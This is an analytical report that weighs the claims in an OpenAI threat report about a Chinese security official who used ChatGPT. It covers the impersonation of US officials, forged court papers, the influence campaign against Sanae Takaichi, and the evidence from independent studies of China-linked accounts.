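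The size of the workforce in Guangdong depends heavily on who is counted. According to CSET, the province's Youth League listed 100 internet commentators, nearly 5,000 "internet propagandists" and over 800,000 volunteers in 2018. Pay is also an unreliable way to decide who counts as staff. According to Harvard Magazine's *China's Social-Media Smoke Screen*, an article on the research by King and colleagues, most of the people who wrote the posts were government employees who did it in their free time, apparently for no extra money. The user's 300 operators sound more like a specialized police team than a share of these millions.

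### Is "industrialized" the right word?

Axios quoted Ben Nimmo telling reporters that the activity was "not just about trolling, it's industrialized". NDTV's *A Secret Chinese Campaign Was Exposed By 1 Mistake* includes a fuller version of the quotation, taken from CNN, in which Nimmo was describing "Chinese modern transnational repression", not just the posting.

The word fits well with the user's account of how the work was organized. The user described provincial teams with a shared stock of methods and regular reports on output, which would let the work continue after any one employee left. Baker's word, "bureaucratized", fits at least as well and doesn't imply that the output was huge.

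The volume of posts supports the word "industrialized" better on Chinese networks than on Western platforms. If the province's 300 operators made even 2 million posts on Chinese networks in a year, each would have made about 27 per working day, which is plausible for people who copy and paste. The unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms would come to only about 167 for each of the same operators. Both calculations assume that figures from different status reports cover the same people, which OpenAI has not established.

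The figures do not show whether the operations were growing. Baker called the system "maturing", and Axios wrote that Chinese law enforcement "has built and is expanding" its strategy. To check these descriptions, outsiders would need the same count from at least two dates, but OpenAI has published only one undated value for each count.

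## Impersonated US immigration officials and forged court documents

The user said Chinese operators had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident and had forged US court documents to get something removed from social media. Reporters repeated these two claims most often, and Lyngaas put the impersonation in the first sentence of CNN's story. The claims are also among the hardest to check. OpenAI covered both in three sentences and did not match either to anything visible online.

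Operators "disguised themselves as US immigration officials" to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI doesn't name the dissident, and describes them as "apparently based in the United States", so it probably had to infer the location. It gives no date and doesn't say whether the operators visited, phoned or wrote, or whether the dissident believed them. "Disguised" suggests a visit, but NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* (2026) says the operators "sent warnings".

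According to the user, a Chinese security official said that operators had forged US county court documents and sent them to a social media platform "in the hope of triggering a takedown". The official added that the attempt "had not been carried through to its conclusion" but showed potential. OpenAI does not name the platform or the county.

### Errors in press accounts

Some outlets make the forgery sound more successful or more common than OpenAI's report does. Briefly's *The Chinese government's ChatGPT account revealed a global operation to silence dissidents*, which excerpts a Business Insider story, refers to "instances" of forgery and to documents that operatives submitted to "platforms". OpenAI described one attempt at one platform, and the excerpts don't mention that the operators left it unfinished. Chinascope, relaying an Epoch Times story, calls the effort "unsuccessful", which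 is closer but still implies that the platform refused. Taiwan News correctly reports that the effort "was never fully carried out".

The sources also disagree about what the operators wanted removed. Lyngaas wrote that it was a dissident's account, and Business Insider wrote that it was certain posts. OpenAI wrote only "a takedown" in its report, though its staff may have told reporters more at the press briefing.

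OpenAI's own summary probably contributed to the confusion. It lists "forging documents and impersonating US officials" among the user's tactics without indicating that the forgery attempt did not succeed. Someone who read only the first page would reasonably assume that both had worked.

It is also a mistake to attribute the forgery to the user or to ChatGPT. NTD wrote that the user "described creating fake documents", but the user was quoting an official about other people's work. OpenAI gives no sign that ChatGPT made the court papers, though NTD's readers could easily conclude that it did, because NTD also wrote that actors linked to China had used OpenAI's tools to draft content and create personas. ChatGPT did produce forged legal credentials in another case in the same edition. The operators of the False Witness scam used it to make fake attorney registration records and a New York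 State Bar Association membership card, but OpenAI does not connect that scam to the user.

### Why a fake immigration official could frighten a dissident

Asylum applicants need the US government's permission to stay, and a refusal could mean going back to the government they criticized. Criticizing the CCP is not a crime in the United States, but a recent arrival may not be sure of that, especially after living in a country where police arrest people for what they post. An impostor would not need to threaten deportation explicitly, because the supposed official's job would already imply it.

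Asylum decisions can take years. *He escaped China. Harassment followed him to a New York courtroom* (Tsai, 2025), published by Radio Free Asia, describes the case of Ma Ju, a Hui Muslim activist on Long Island. Ma had been waiting on an asylum claim for about four years when a woman delivered legal papers to the door on Christmas Eve 2023. Ma thought it might be a joke and later used a translation app to understand them. The papers were real, and a Chinese state-owned company wanted the Nassau County court to enforce a Chinese judgment for $12.5 million. The court eventually ordered Ma to pay, and Ma was appealing when the article came out.

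Ma's case shows how hard it can be for an exile to tell a real American official or document from a fake one, though it doesn't corroborate anything the user wrote. It also shows that a Chinese state company with the money and patience for a lawsuit could pressure a dissident through an American court without forging anything.

The FBI has issued several warnings about fake officials who threaten Chinese people in the United States, but these impostors pose as Chinese officials rather than American ones, and they usually want money. In April 2023, the FBI's *Criminals Pose as Chinese Authorities to Target US-based Chinese Community* warned that fraudsters were exploiting Beijing's well-known harassment of people abroad to make their stories plausible. A second warning followed in January 2024, the FBI's *Chinese Police Imposters Incorporate Aggressive Tactics to Target U.S.-Based Chinese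 Community*, which was particularly concerned with Chinese students at American universities. It describes how the fraud works:

1. A caller who claims to be from a phone company, a shop or the Chinese embassy tells the victim that their personal details have come up in a fraud investigation.
2. A supposed Chinese police officer takes over, shows false credentials and charges, and threatens the victim with arrest or presses them to return to China for trial.
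3. The criminals persuade the victim to accept video and audio monitoring around the clock and to discuss the case with nobody.
4. They demand a large payment as bail or as proof of innocence.

These cases make the user's claim more plausible in one respect, because they show that a stranger with false credentials can control someone's behaviour for days. They are not evidence that Chinese operators have posed as American officials. The FBI sometimes does not clearly distinguish fraud from state harassment. In an episode of its podcast, *Inside the FBI*, it says that scammers who pretend to be Chinese police are "engaging in transnational repression", which it defines in the same passage as something a foreign government does.

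The Newsmax article *FBI Warns of China Harassing Dissidents in Texas* (2025) reports on a warning that the FBI's Houston office posted on X. The post said the Chinese government "may be physically intimidating, cyberstalking, and harassing" critics of the CCP in Texas. The part Newsmax quoted doesn't mention impersonation.

In its January 2024 warning, the FBI also advises people to find the agency's contact details in a public source and ask it directly whether it contacted them, because callers can disguise their numbers. This would help against a false immigration officer, but an asylum seeker may be reluctant to call the immigration authorities and ask whether they are in trouble. A dissident who believed the impersonator would not know there was anything to report.

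### Why forge a court order?

Companies give a court order more weight than an ordinary complaint. According to a blog post by Lumen (2017), a Harvard-based project that collects takedown requests, Google requires a court order before it will remove allegedly defamatory material in the United States. Getting one normally takes a difficult and expensive lawsuit, which a forger can skip.

People were using forged court documents to try to get online material removed long before the user wrote about it. According to Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices*, Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, heard of a few falsified requests in the summer of 2016 and began looking for more in Lumen's database of about eleven million notices. His blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, later quoted a London *Times* article which said that at least 75 fake court documents had been sent to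 Google. One of them, purportedly from the UK Supreme Court, was meant to make Google stop listing the newspaper's own article about an online pharmacy.

At least one forger has pleaded guilty, in *U.S. v. Lichterman*, another case covered on The Volokh Conspiracy. Volokh (2021) wrote in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, a law review article on such schemes, that their "sheer magnitude and brazenness" surprised him. Someone then tried to get Google to delist that article too by claiming to own the copyright, as Volokh recounted in *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*.

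A county court is a sensible choice for a forger. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and their courts don't share one format or one public index of cases, so a reviewer at a technology company is unlikely to know what an order from a particular county should look like. But the reviewer can call the court clerk and ask whether the case exists. If it doesn't, the forgery fails, which is one possible explanation for the unfinished attempt.

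Most of the known forgeries were attempts by private people and businesses to remove links from search results. Getting a dissident's account closed this way would be harder, because a defamation order normally covers particular statements, so a demand to silence someone altogether would look odd. Still, the official had some reason to think the method showed potential, since people with far fewer resources had often thought it worth trying.

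### US offences and the absence of charges

Several American laws could apply if the user's claims are true.

| Law | Offence | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 912 | Pretending to be a federal officer and acting as one | The closest fit for the impersonation; up to three years in prison |
| 18 U.S.C. § 951 | Acting in the United States as a foreign government's agent without notifying the Attorney General | Possible in either case, but only if someone acted inside the country; up to ten years |
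| 18 U.S.C. § 2261A | Stalking, including by electronic means | Possible if the warning was part of repeated harassment; difficult to apply to one phone call |
| 18 U.S.C. § 505 | Forging a federal judge's signature or a federal court's seal | Does not cover a county court |
| State forgery laws, such as New York Penal Law § 170.10 | Forging official documents | The closest fit for the county court papers |

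Under the text in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 912*, it is enough that someone pretends to be a federal official and "acts as such", so prosecutors would not have to show that the false immigration officials asked for money. An impostor who warns someone that they have broken the law would probably qualify. Prosecutors seldom use the section. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 912*, a page of federal court statistics, lists 21 prosecutions in the 2026 fiscal year up to June.

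None of these laws mentions transnational repression. The *Stop TNR Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill, would define the term and add up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine to the sentence for any federal crime that involved it. According to the bill, such conduct often breaks existing law, but the lack of a definition makes it harder for officials to identify. The proposed definition covers attempts to stop people from exercising their free-speech rights by harassing them, and it applies to operators abroad who use computers in the United States. The added penalties would apply only to federal offences, so they would not lengthen a sentence for forgery under state law.

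Martina (2026) reported for Reuters that Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, introduced the bill on 14 July. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's page *Stop Transnational Repression Act of 2026 (S.4967)* lists it as pending in the Senate.

No criminal investigation or charge over the impersonation or forgery had become public by early December 2026. Members of the House Select Committee on the CCP said they were reviewing OpenAI's findings, NTD reported, but a congressional committee cannot prosecute. In a case about other conduct, a grand jury indicted a Chinese citizen on 1 December for acting as an unregistered foreign agent and making false statements, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026).

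The lack of charges is weak evidence about whether the user told the truth. Investigators may be working in secret, and a case with no named victim, place or date is difficult to open. If the operators were in China, American prosecutors could charge them, as they charged Chinese police officers in 2023, but would have little chance of arresting them.

### Offline pressure inside China

The user's other offline examples took place in China. In one, police arrested and interrogated a young woman "on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet". OpenAI doesn't say how the police connected her to the tweet, what the tweet contained, or what happened to her afterwards. Taiwan News wrote that the arrest was "for posting" the tweet, omitting that she was only a suspect.

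The user also described how officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up posters about the person in their home town. The suspect could lose a job or home without the police bringing a charge. Even an employer or landlord who doesn't believe the accusation has a good reason to get rid of someone the police are interested in.

In the third example, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures "as if they were authentic". OpenAI doesn't explain "authentic", but the officers presumably wanted the posters to look like the work of angry neighbours. The critic would then see that the family's home town had supposedly turned against them and that somebody knew where the relatives lived. Taiwan News reported that the posters were near the homes of critics themselves,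 which misses that the tactic works even when the critic is out of reach.

These claims are easier to believe than the American ones because they require only ordinary police powers and printed material, but they are no better documented. OpenAI does not identify the woman, the critic or the towns, or say whether the user's own unit was involved.

### Who could confirm or refute the claims

OpenAI wrote that some of the user's claims would require evidence that only social media platforms have, and that others concern offline activity "beyond the scope of open-source investigation". The claim about forged court documents is one that would require the platforms' evidence, while the claim about impersonating US immigration officials concerns offline activity.

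| Claim | Useful records | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| False immigration officials | Messages, call logs or door-camera footage; records of any genuine official contact | The dissident; US immigration agencies; the FBI, if anyone reported it |
| Forged court papers | The documents and the request that came with them; the court's list of cases | The platform; the county court clerk |
| Arrest over a tweet | Detention and interrogation records | Chinese police; the woman, her family or a lawyer |
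| False accusations | Letters, messages or testimony | Employers, landlords and the people accused |
| Hostile posters | The photographs; testimony from people who saw the posters | People who saved the pictures; the critic's relatives and neighbours |

The immigration agencies' records matter because real officers might have contacted the dissident and the user's colleagues might have claimed credit for it. A platform that still had the court papers could call the county clerk and settle most of the question of whether they were forged. But a platform that found no such papers would rule out only itself, and the user claimed to work across hundreds of platforms.

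Outside researchers cannot currently obtain Chinese police records. The posters offer them the best chance of confirming the incident, because the officers supposedly put the photographs online. A critic who recognized the incident could show where the posters had hung and when the pictures first appeared, but proving who put them up would still require a witness or a police document.

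## The plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, from request to posts

Outsiders can check very little of what the user wrote about operations abroad, but the campaign against Sanae Takaichi is a partial exception. OpenAI saw a plan for it in mid-October 2025 and a status report about two weeks later. Its investigators then found posts online that resembled what both described.

### Takaichi's message on Inner Mongolia

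Takaichi's criticism before the user's request was probably a message she sent to a conference in Japan's parliament buildings on 1 October 2025. The Southern Mongolian Human Rights Information Center (SMHRIC, 2025) in New York published an English translation. Takaichi wrote as president of a group of Japanese lawmakers who support Southern Mongolia, the name many activists use for Inner Mongolia. She expressed "deep indignation" that the CCP's oppression there continued, and pledged to keep working with the group's members for the region's freedom.

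The occasion made Takaichi's message more provocative than an ordinary statement about human rights. The conference marked the centenary of the Inner Mongolian People's Party, and according to SMHRIC, the organizers chose China's National Day as a deliberate signal to Beijing. The Office of Tibet, Japan (2025), whose representative spoke at the commemorations, wrote that the organizers wanted to protest against what they consider the Chinese occupation of their homeland. Takaichi's message greeted a "movement for freedom and independence", which the Chinese government would probably regard as support for separatism.

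Takaichi sent the message three days before she won the LDP leadership. Attendees at a second conference in parliament also heard it on 9 October, when she was likely to become the next prime minister. According to SMHRIC, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, replied that using human rights to vilify China was "doomed to fail". The user made the request to ChatGPT within about a week of the second conference. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the Foreign Ministry knew about the request.

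### The six-part plan and ChatGPT's refusal

The user already had the outline of a campaign and wanted ChatGPT to help turn it into a plan. OpenAI lists six elements, five of which reappeared in the status report at the end of the month.

| Element | What the user proposed in mid-October | Late-October status report |
|---|---|---|
| Negative comments | Post criticism of Takaichi and amplify it | Included |
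| Immigration | Criticize her stance on immigrants; use fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents to complain to Japanese politicians | Included |
| Cost of living | Use fake social media accounts and co-opt Japanese internet users to create pressure online | Included |
| The far right | Accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings | Included |
| US tariffs | Stir up anger at the tariffs, so that relations with America distract from relations with China | Included |
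| Inner Mongolia | Spread positive comments about conditions there | Absent |

Only the last element of the plan addressed what Takaichi had said about Inner Mongolia. It is the best evidence in the plan that her message prompted it, since the other elements have no obvious connection to the region. Those elements used complaints that Japanese people might already have, so a farmer angry about tariffs could share a post about tariffs without having an opinion on Inner Mongolia. This would also make the campaign hard to recognize, because many people in Japan genuinely object to Takaichi's politics.

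ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending prompts for a time. Jiji Press reported that the user had also asked ChatGPT to post and spread negative comments. But in OpenAI's account, the posting was part of the proposed campaign, which the user wanted ChatGPT to help plan.

At the end of October, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Axios and CyberScoop both say this was weeks after the refusal, and OpenAI's dates suggest about two. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, probably with help from another AI model. The refusal delayed it only briefly, if at all, because the earliest posts OpenAI found also date from late October. The user had worked out the main themes before asking ChatGPT for help, so the operators may not have needed much more advice.

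OpenAI doesn't explain why the status report left out Inner Mongolia. The operators may have realized that cheerful posts about the region would remind Japanese readers of what Takaichi had said, or they may not have got round to writing them. The omission is slight evidence that the user was reporting real work, because someone who had only rewritten the plan in the past tense would have had little reason to drop one of its six parts.

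In the status report, the user also claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags, neither of which OpenAI lists as part of the plan. OpenAI doesn't name the influencers or say whether any agreed.

By then, Takaichi was prime minister. She met Xi Jinping for their first summit on 31 October and called their discussion "very substantive and meaningful", according to *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae regarding the Japan-China Summit Meeting* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025). At about the same time, the user was asking ChatGPT to improve a report on the campaign to discredit her.

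### How OpenAI matched the hashtag

OpenAI published one hashtag from the set, 右翼共生者, which it translates as "right-wing symbiont". A symbiont is an organism that lives closely with another, so the phrase presumably means that Takaichi and the far right depend on each other.

The investigators searched for the phrase and found a small number of posts containing it from late October on X, Google's blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese artists' community Pixiv. They then compared the posts with the themes in the status report. The memes accompanying the hashtag accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about what US tariffs were doing to Japanese agriculture.

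One of the Blogspot memes showed Takaichi edited into a picture of Mitsuhiro Kimura, the representative of the Japanese nationalist group Issuikai. The caption claimed that the two had met in secret. Another post announced a "50% tariff shock" and said American beef had taken half of Japan's market. Its title was in Chinese, although the meme's caption was in Japanese. A Chinese title is a strange choice for a Japanese audience and suggests that the person who posted it normally worked in Chinese.

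The published examples do not cover the whole plan. In OpenAI's newsletter, Baker wrote that the posts also tried to inflame arguments about immigration and economic strain. But none of the examples in the threat report concerns immigration, so readers can't check whether the posts matched that part of the plan.

The investigators also found that the accounts' creation dates clustered around late October. The Blogspot account was registered in October. A Pixiv account made all its posts on 27 October, and a YouTube channel was created the same day. These dates fit a campaign that began after the mid-October request and was under way when the user wrote the status report.

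In November, accounts began posting a different version of the hashtag, 右翼の共生者. The added character, の, links nouns in Japanese, somewhat like "of" in English. OpenAI considers the new version more idiomatic. The original can be read as either Chinese or Japanese, so a Chinese speaker may have coined it and someone with better Japanese may have corrected it.

Similar wording alone would not prove that the same people used both versions. But the accounts with the new hashtag posted the same memes, and the YouTube channel used both. It uploaded the same video of Takaichi three times:

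- on 27 October, under the English title "Right-wing Symbiotes"
- on 6 November, with the original hashtag
- on 18 November, with the corrected hashtag

OpenAI reasonably took this as a sign that the same operators had updated the phrase. The channel is stronger evidence than the memes, because anyone can copy a meme from another account.

The accounts with the new hashtag also criticized Takaichi in English for her remark about Taiwan, a subject that was not in the October plan. Three days after making the remark, she had refused to withdraw it, saying it was consistent with the government's existing position, according to The Nation Thailand's *Takaichi declines to withdraw remark over Taiwan contingency* (2025). The operators were evidently willing to adapt to the news. The plan had concentrated on Japanese politics, but their use of English suggests that they also hoped to reach people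 outside Japan.

### How much the hashtag proves

The hashtag is much better evidence than a match to an old event that the user could have read about, such as the false claims about Jie Lijian's death. A match to an old event is also more likely to be a coincidence. If a user describes an attack on a famous dissident without giving a date, investigators can search years of hostile posts and may find something similar.

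The hashtag is much less likely to be a coincidence, because the user supplied an exact phrase that investigators could search for. The plan also matters, because the user proposed the far-right accusations and the anger about tariffs before the matching posts appeared.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance of finding such a hashtag if the user has a real connection to the campaign, and a 0.1% chance if the user has none. Finding it would multiply the odds of a real connection by 500. Someone without a connection might easily mention an old event that the press has covered. If the chance of that were 20%, compared with 50% for someone with a connection, finding the event online would multiply the odds by only 2.5.

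The themes are weaker evidence than the phrase, because Takaichi is an ultraconservative and opponents who had never heard of the plan might well accuse her of being close to the far right. On their own, those accusations would have been little evidence that the posts were connected to the plan.

Even the phrase doesn't show who posted it. The user's own unit might have run the accounts, but so might another police team or a contractor. The unit could have claimed credit for another agency's posts, or its staff might have posted a few times mainly to have something to report. In all these cases, the user could have known the hashtag and written truthfully that somebody had launched it.

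OpenAI also noted that the use of Blogspot and Pixiv resembled activity by the Spamouflage network that Meta had reported in 2023. The resemblance is modest evidence that Spamouflage was responsible, because anyone can use both sites and other operators could have copied the method after reading Meta's findings.

The user claimed to have launched a set of hashtags, but OpenAI published only this one and its later variant. The others could provide another test. If several unusual phrases from the status report had appeared online in the same week, coincidence would be even harder to believe. If most had not appeared, the user might have exaggerated what the operators did, or the platforms might have removed the posts. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the hashtags it searched for.

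### The X account that had attacked Teacher Li

One X account connects the campaign against Takaichi with two of the user's other targets. On 19 November, it posted five tweets with the original hashtag, accusing her of far-right connections and warmongering. One called her "one of the most dangerous women in the world". A sixth tweet had the same style but no hashtag.

Before those tweets, the account had been active only from 13 to 17 January 2025, when it replied nine times to a single tweet by the dissident Teacher Li. Li had quoted a study by the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted Li and the group and accused them of being foreign spies. One included a meme that labelled Dinah Gardner, the group's research director, a spy. Another mocked its founder, Peter Dahlin, with a picture of the killing of George Floyd and a sarcastic caption about human rights in America.

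Chinese police arrested Dahlin in January 2016. OpenAI's caption says they had arrested him "a few days earlier", presumably meaning before the date of the press photo in the meme, but readers could easily take it to mean January 2025.

The account's history fits the status reports well, since the user had described efforts to harass Li and attacks on Safeguard Defenders. Its posting pattern also looks more like that of an account somebody kept for assignments than that of a person who disliked all three targets, who might post about them now and then. The account attacked Li and Safeguard Defenders for five days, then posted nothing for ten months until it turned to Takaichi under an obscure hashtag.

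There are other explanations. Fake accounts change hands, so one group could have made the January replies and another the November tweets. A Chinese nationalist with no employer could also have found the hashtag and copied it, though this would take some luck because so few people were using it. OpenAI describes only one such account and doesn't say that the user mentioned these replies.

The account also differed from the YouTube channel, which had used the corrected hashtag the day before. If the same operation ran both, the correction had not reached everyone, which would be unsurprising if separate teams worked from the same instructions. But the account could also have belonged to someone outside the operation who had copied an older post.

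### Few views and almost 200 removed accounts

The posts that investigators found seem to have reached almost nobody. None of the three YouTube uploads had more than four views on 28 November, although the first had been online for a month. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Typically, nobody had liked, shared or replied to the tweets and Pixiv posts. OpenAI thought many of the posts had probably not reached a genuine audience. Some of the views may have come from the operators checking their own work.

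These figures describe what was left in late November, long after the platforms had removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days, by the user's count. OpenAI acknowledged that this made its evidence "likely incomplete". It doesn't say how many accounts it found, but if it found ten and the user's count is right, investigators saw about 5% of the total.

The missing accounts might have been more successful than the surviving ones. An account that attracts attention is more likely to draw complaints, which may lead a platform to look at it more closely. If this happened, OpenAI's investigators were left with the accounts that hardly anyone had noticed, and their figures understate the campaign's reach.

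But platforms also remove new accounts for their behavior, such as when someone creates many at once and they all post the same picture. Such accounts may have no readers when they are removed. The speed of the removals makes this more likely, since a new account seldom builds an audience in a few days. There is no public evidence that the missing accounts had gone viral.

The removals also affect the argument about the rare hashtag. Investigators judged its rarity from the posts that remained a month later, and it may have been more common for a few days in October. If 200 accounts had posted it five times each, an uninvolved person could have come across any of 1,000 posts. The match would still be strong, because that person would also have had to write a matching plan two weeks earlier.

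A search by hashtag misses other posts too. The linking account's sixth tweet had no hashtag, and investigators could connect it to the campaign only because they had already found the other five. They could easily have missed an account that never used either phrase. Their published checks also stopped in November, so the checks don't cover the campaigns against Takaichi that other researchers found around the February 2026 election.

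The platforms could settle some of this if they still have the deleted posts, but OpenAI doesn't say which platforms removed the accounts. Japanese politicians may also have evidence, because the user had proposed sending them complaints from fake foreign residents. An office that kept its email from October 2025 could check whether the people who wrote to it about Takaichi and immigration were real.

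## Independent studies of China-linked campaigns against Takaichi

Researchers who had never seen the user's chats also found networks of accounts that attacked Takaichi, most of them active around the election of 8 February 2026. Two Japanese newspapers reported such networks on 22 and 23 February, just before OpenAI published its report. A Washington think tank published its findings on 26 February, but its researcher was already recording view counts two weeks earlier. Neither the newspapers nor the think tank can have found the networks through OpenAI's report.

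### Accounts active around the February election

The think tank was the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a nonprofit that works to counter threats from America's adversaries. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes more than 330 fake accounts that posted on X, Tumblr, Blogspot, Quora and YouTube between December 2025 and February 2026. The accounts formed six clusters, each with its own subject. The largest, with 151 accounts, targeted Americans and blamed President Trump for the fentanyl crisis.

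Another cluster attacked Takaichi. According to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld, it consisted of 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels, about 13% of a network of "at least 327" accounts. The posts accused Takaichi of corruption and presented her as a reckless, "cult-backed" leader who was driving Japan toward war. Maria Riofrio, the FDD researcher, grouped the accounts by their pro-China narratives, overlapping hashtags and other similarities.

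OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a larger figure of around 400 China-linked accounts that used AI-generated images against Takaichi. The entry is not a study, and its text is labeled "AI generated". The figure almost certainly comes from an investigation by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. The Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election* gives more detail. It is a South Korean article that relays Nikkei's findings through the Yonhap news agency.

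Nikkei looked at hashtags that spread on X from mid-January, when news broke that Takaichi would call an early election. One meant "Takaichi Sanae, traitor to the people", and two others called for her resignation. The accounts behind them revealed almost nothing about their owners and posted similar content in coordination. At least 76% of the accounts were created in December or later, and X had restricted or frozen more than 40% by 4 February.

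Many of the posts linked Takaichi to the Unification Church, a religious group whose ties to the LDP became a scandal after the 2022 assassination of former prime minister Shinzo Abe. The OECD entry claims that the campaign "directly led to harm by manipulating public opinion", but Nikkei judged that its effect on the election was limited.

The Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese daily, reported a bigger network the next day, based on work by the analysis firm Japan Nexus Intelligence. The Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election* reports that the firm found about 3,000 X accounts that had all appeared between 19 January, when Takaichi announced the election, and 24 January. About 1,000 accounts wrote posts and the other 2,000 shared them. The posts accused Takaichi of buying votes from the Unification Church, preparing the way for a military buildup,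 and making young people pay more for social security. Each account posted very little. A company official thought the operators had spread the work out because X may lock an account that posts a lot of similar material.

Adding these totals could count some accounts more than once. The 3,000 accounts may include many of Nikkei's 400 and some of FDD's 35, since all of them attacked Takaichi on X in the same weeks. Only a comparison of the account lists would show how much they overlap.

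### Evidence of Chinese origin

The most persuasive evidence linking the Takaichi accounts to China was linguistic and came from Japan Nexus Intelligence. The Japanese posts read like translations, and some hashtags contained simplified Chinese characters. Some images also came from Chinese blogs or state media. A Japanese opponent of Takaichi might well call her a militarist, but would be unlikely to use simplified Chinese. OpenAI found a similar clue in the hashtag that somebody later corrected into better Japanese. These clues suggest a writer from mainland China, but don't show who employed that writer.

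FDD used X's location feature, which placed several accounts in Hong Kong or showed that they had connected through the Chinese version of X's Android app. This evidence is useful because it comes from the platform rather than the posts, but FDD doesn't say how many accounts it applied to or whether any belonged to the Takaichi cluster.

FDD also found that the accounts were busiest during Chinese office hours. This is fairly strong evidence that the accounts posing as American were run from China, but weak evidence for those posing as Japanese, because Tokyo is only one hour ahead of Beijing. The accounts' agreement with Chinese state messaging is even weaker evidence, because Riofrio had used pro-China narratives to pick out the cluster.

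Nikkei said it had confirmed that the accounts it studied were Chinese-linked, but The Asia Business Daily doesn't explain how. Anonymity and coordinated posting would fit any organized network, including one run by Takaichi's opponents in Japan.

Better evidence would have to come from the platforms. A spokesperson for Google, which has private data to draw on, told Reuters that Dragonbridge, another name for Spamouflage, had become more assertive in Asia and was targeting Japan's political leaders. The comment was not specifically about the accounts in FDD's analysis. The Chinese embassy in Washington called that analysis "groundless".

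According to DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, platforms used to help outside researchers more, often giving them data on removed accounts, before critics recast such work as censorship. DiResta's former employer, the Stanford Internet Observatory, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024.

### The surge after the Taiwan remarks

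In another project, the Yomiuri and Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, measured when criticism of Japan increased, regardless of who wrote it. They analysed 400,000 critical posts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*. About 320,000 came from X, in Japanese, English and Chinese, and the rest from the Chinese platform Weibo. The X posts ran from 24 October 2025 to 17 January 2026. This period began two weeks before Takaichi's Taiwan remarks of 7 November, not one week before, as the article says.

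Sakana AI (2026) gives a larger total of 1.1 million posts, presumably all those its system processed before selecting the critical ones. Three language models identified the argument behind each post. For example, they extracted the complaint that Japan was interfering over Taiwan from a demand that Takaichi retract an "erroneous statement", which a search for the word "Taiwan" would have missed. The system then grouped these arguments and generated hypotheses about them. The Yomiuri chose one hypothesis and checked it by interviewing experts and Japanese and Chinese officials.

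That hypothesis concerned a delay in the criticism, which was sparse for the first three days after Takaichi spoke. Criticism rose briefly on 10 November, when China's Foreign Ministry criticized her, and surged on 13 and 14 November, when China summoned the Japanese ambassador. Weibo accounts affiliated with the CCP showed a similar pattern. The Yomiuri concluded that the Chinese government had probably waited six days to see how Japan would respond, then begun posting on a large scale.

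The dates fit, but a simpler explanation for at least part of the surge is that ordinary people were posting about a major diplomatic row in the news. The sample was of critical posts, not fake accounts, so it could include state media, sincere Chinese nationalists and Japanese voters who disliked Takaichi. The system also generates so many hypotheses that some will fit the data by chance, which makes the interviews important. One Japanese official told the Yomiuri that the finding seemed plausible, but called China's decision-making a "black box". Sakana AI also has a commercial interest, since it names defence and intelligence as a core part of its business.

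Covert activity against Takaichi began before the surge. The posts that OpenAI matched to the user's status report started in late October, and they were probably far too few to stand out among 320,000.

### Open state messaging

Chinese state bodies conducted much of the campaign against Takaichi under their own names rather than through fake accounts. On 18 November, the state broadcaster CCTV released a hip-hop video that called her a "troublemaker", according to *From hip-hop song to satirical cartoons, China-Japan row ratchets up online* (Kok, 2025). Sim counted four signed attacks in nine days in the CCP's main newspaper, in *China’s People’s Daily goes into anti-Takaichi overdrive, warning of Japan’s ‘demise’*. *China’s Disinformation Campaign and the Implications for Japan* (Soh, 2025) reports that China's ambassador to the United Nations wrote two letters of protest to the secretary-general.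 The state-run Global Times questioned Japan's sovereignty over Okinawa.

The Strategist's *Normalising disinformation* (2025), an article based on research by Japan Nexus Intelligence and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that Beijing is shifting from covert networks to open channels such as embassies and state media, which reach more people and which platforms are less likely to remove. The article's most striking figure is weak evidence of this shift. Mentions of China's official name for its war against Japan rose from about 16,800 in 2024 to about 780,100 in the first ten months of 2025, but 2025 was the 80th anniversary of the war's end. Covert networks were also still active around the February election, as The Strategist had expected.

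On 19 November, the Chinese embassy in Australia posted four videos on X attacking Japan and Takaichi. The X account that had earlier attacked Teacher Li posted its anti-Takaichi tweets on the same day. The timing is poor evidence of coordination, because Chinese sources were attacking Takaichi almost every day that month.

Some accounts are hard to place in either category. Asia News Network's *Videos plagiarised, reposted with false subtitles claiming Japan’s ‘Ryukyu belongs to China’* describes an X account based in China that took Japanese videos, including a promotional clip, and added subtitles about Chinese territorial claims. It had posted about 15 such videos since Takaichi's Taiwan remarks. The account was deceptive, but it could belong to a propagandist or an ordinary nationalist.

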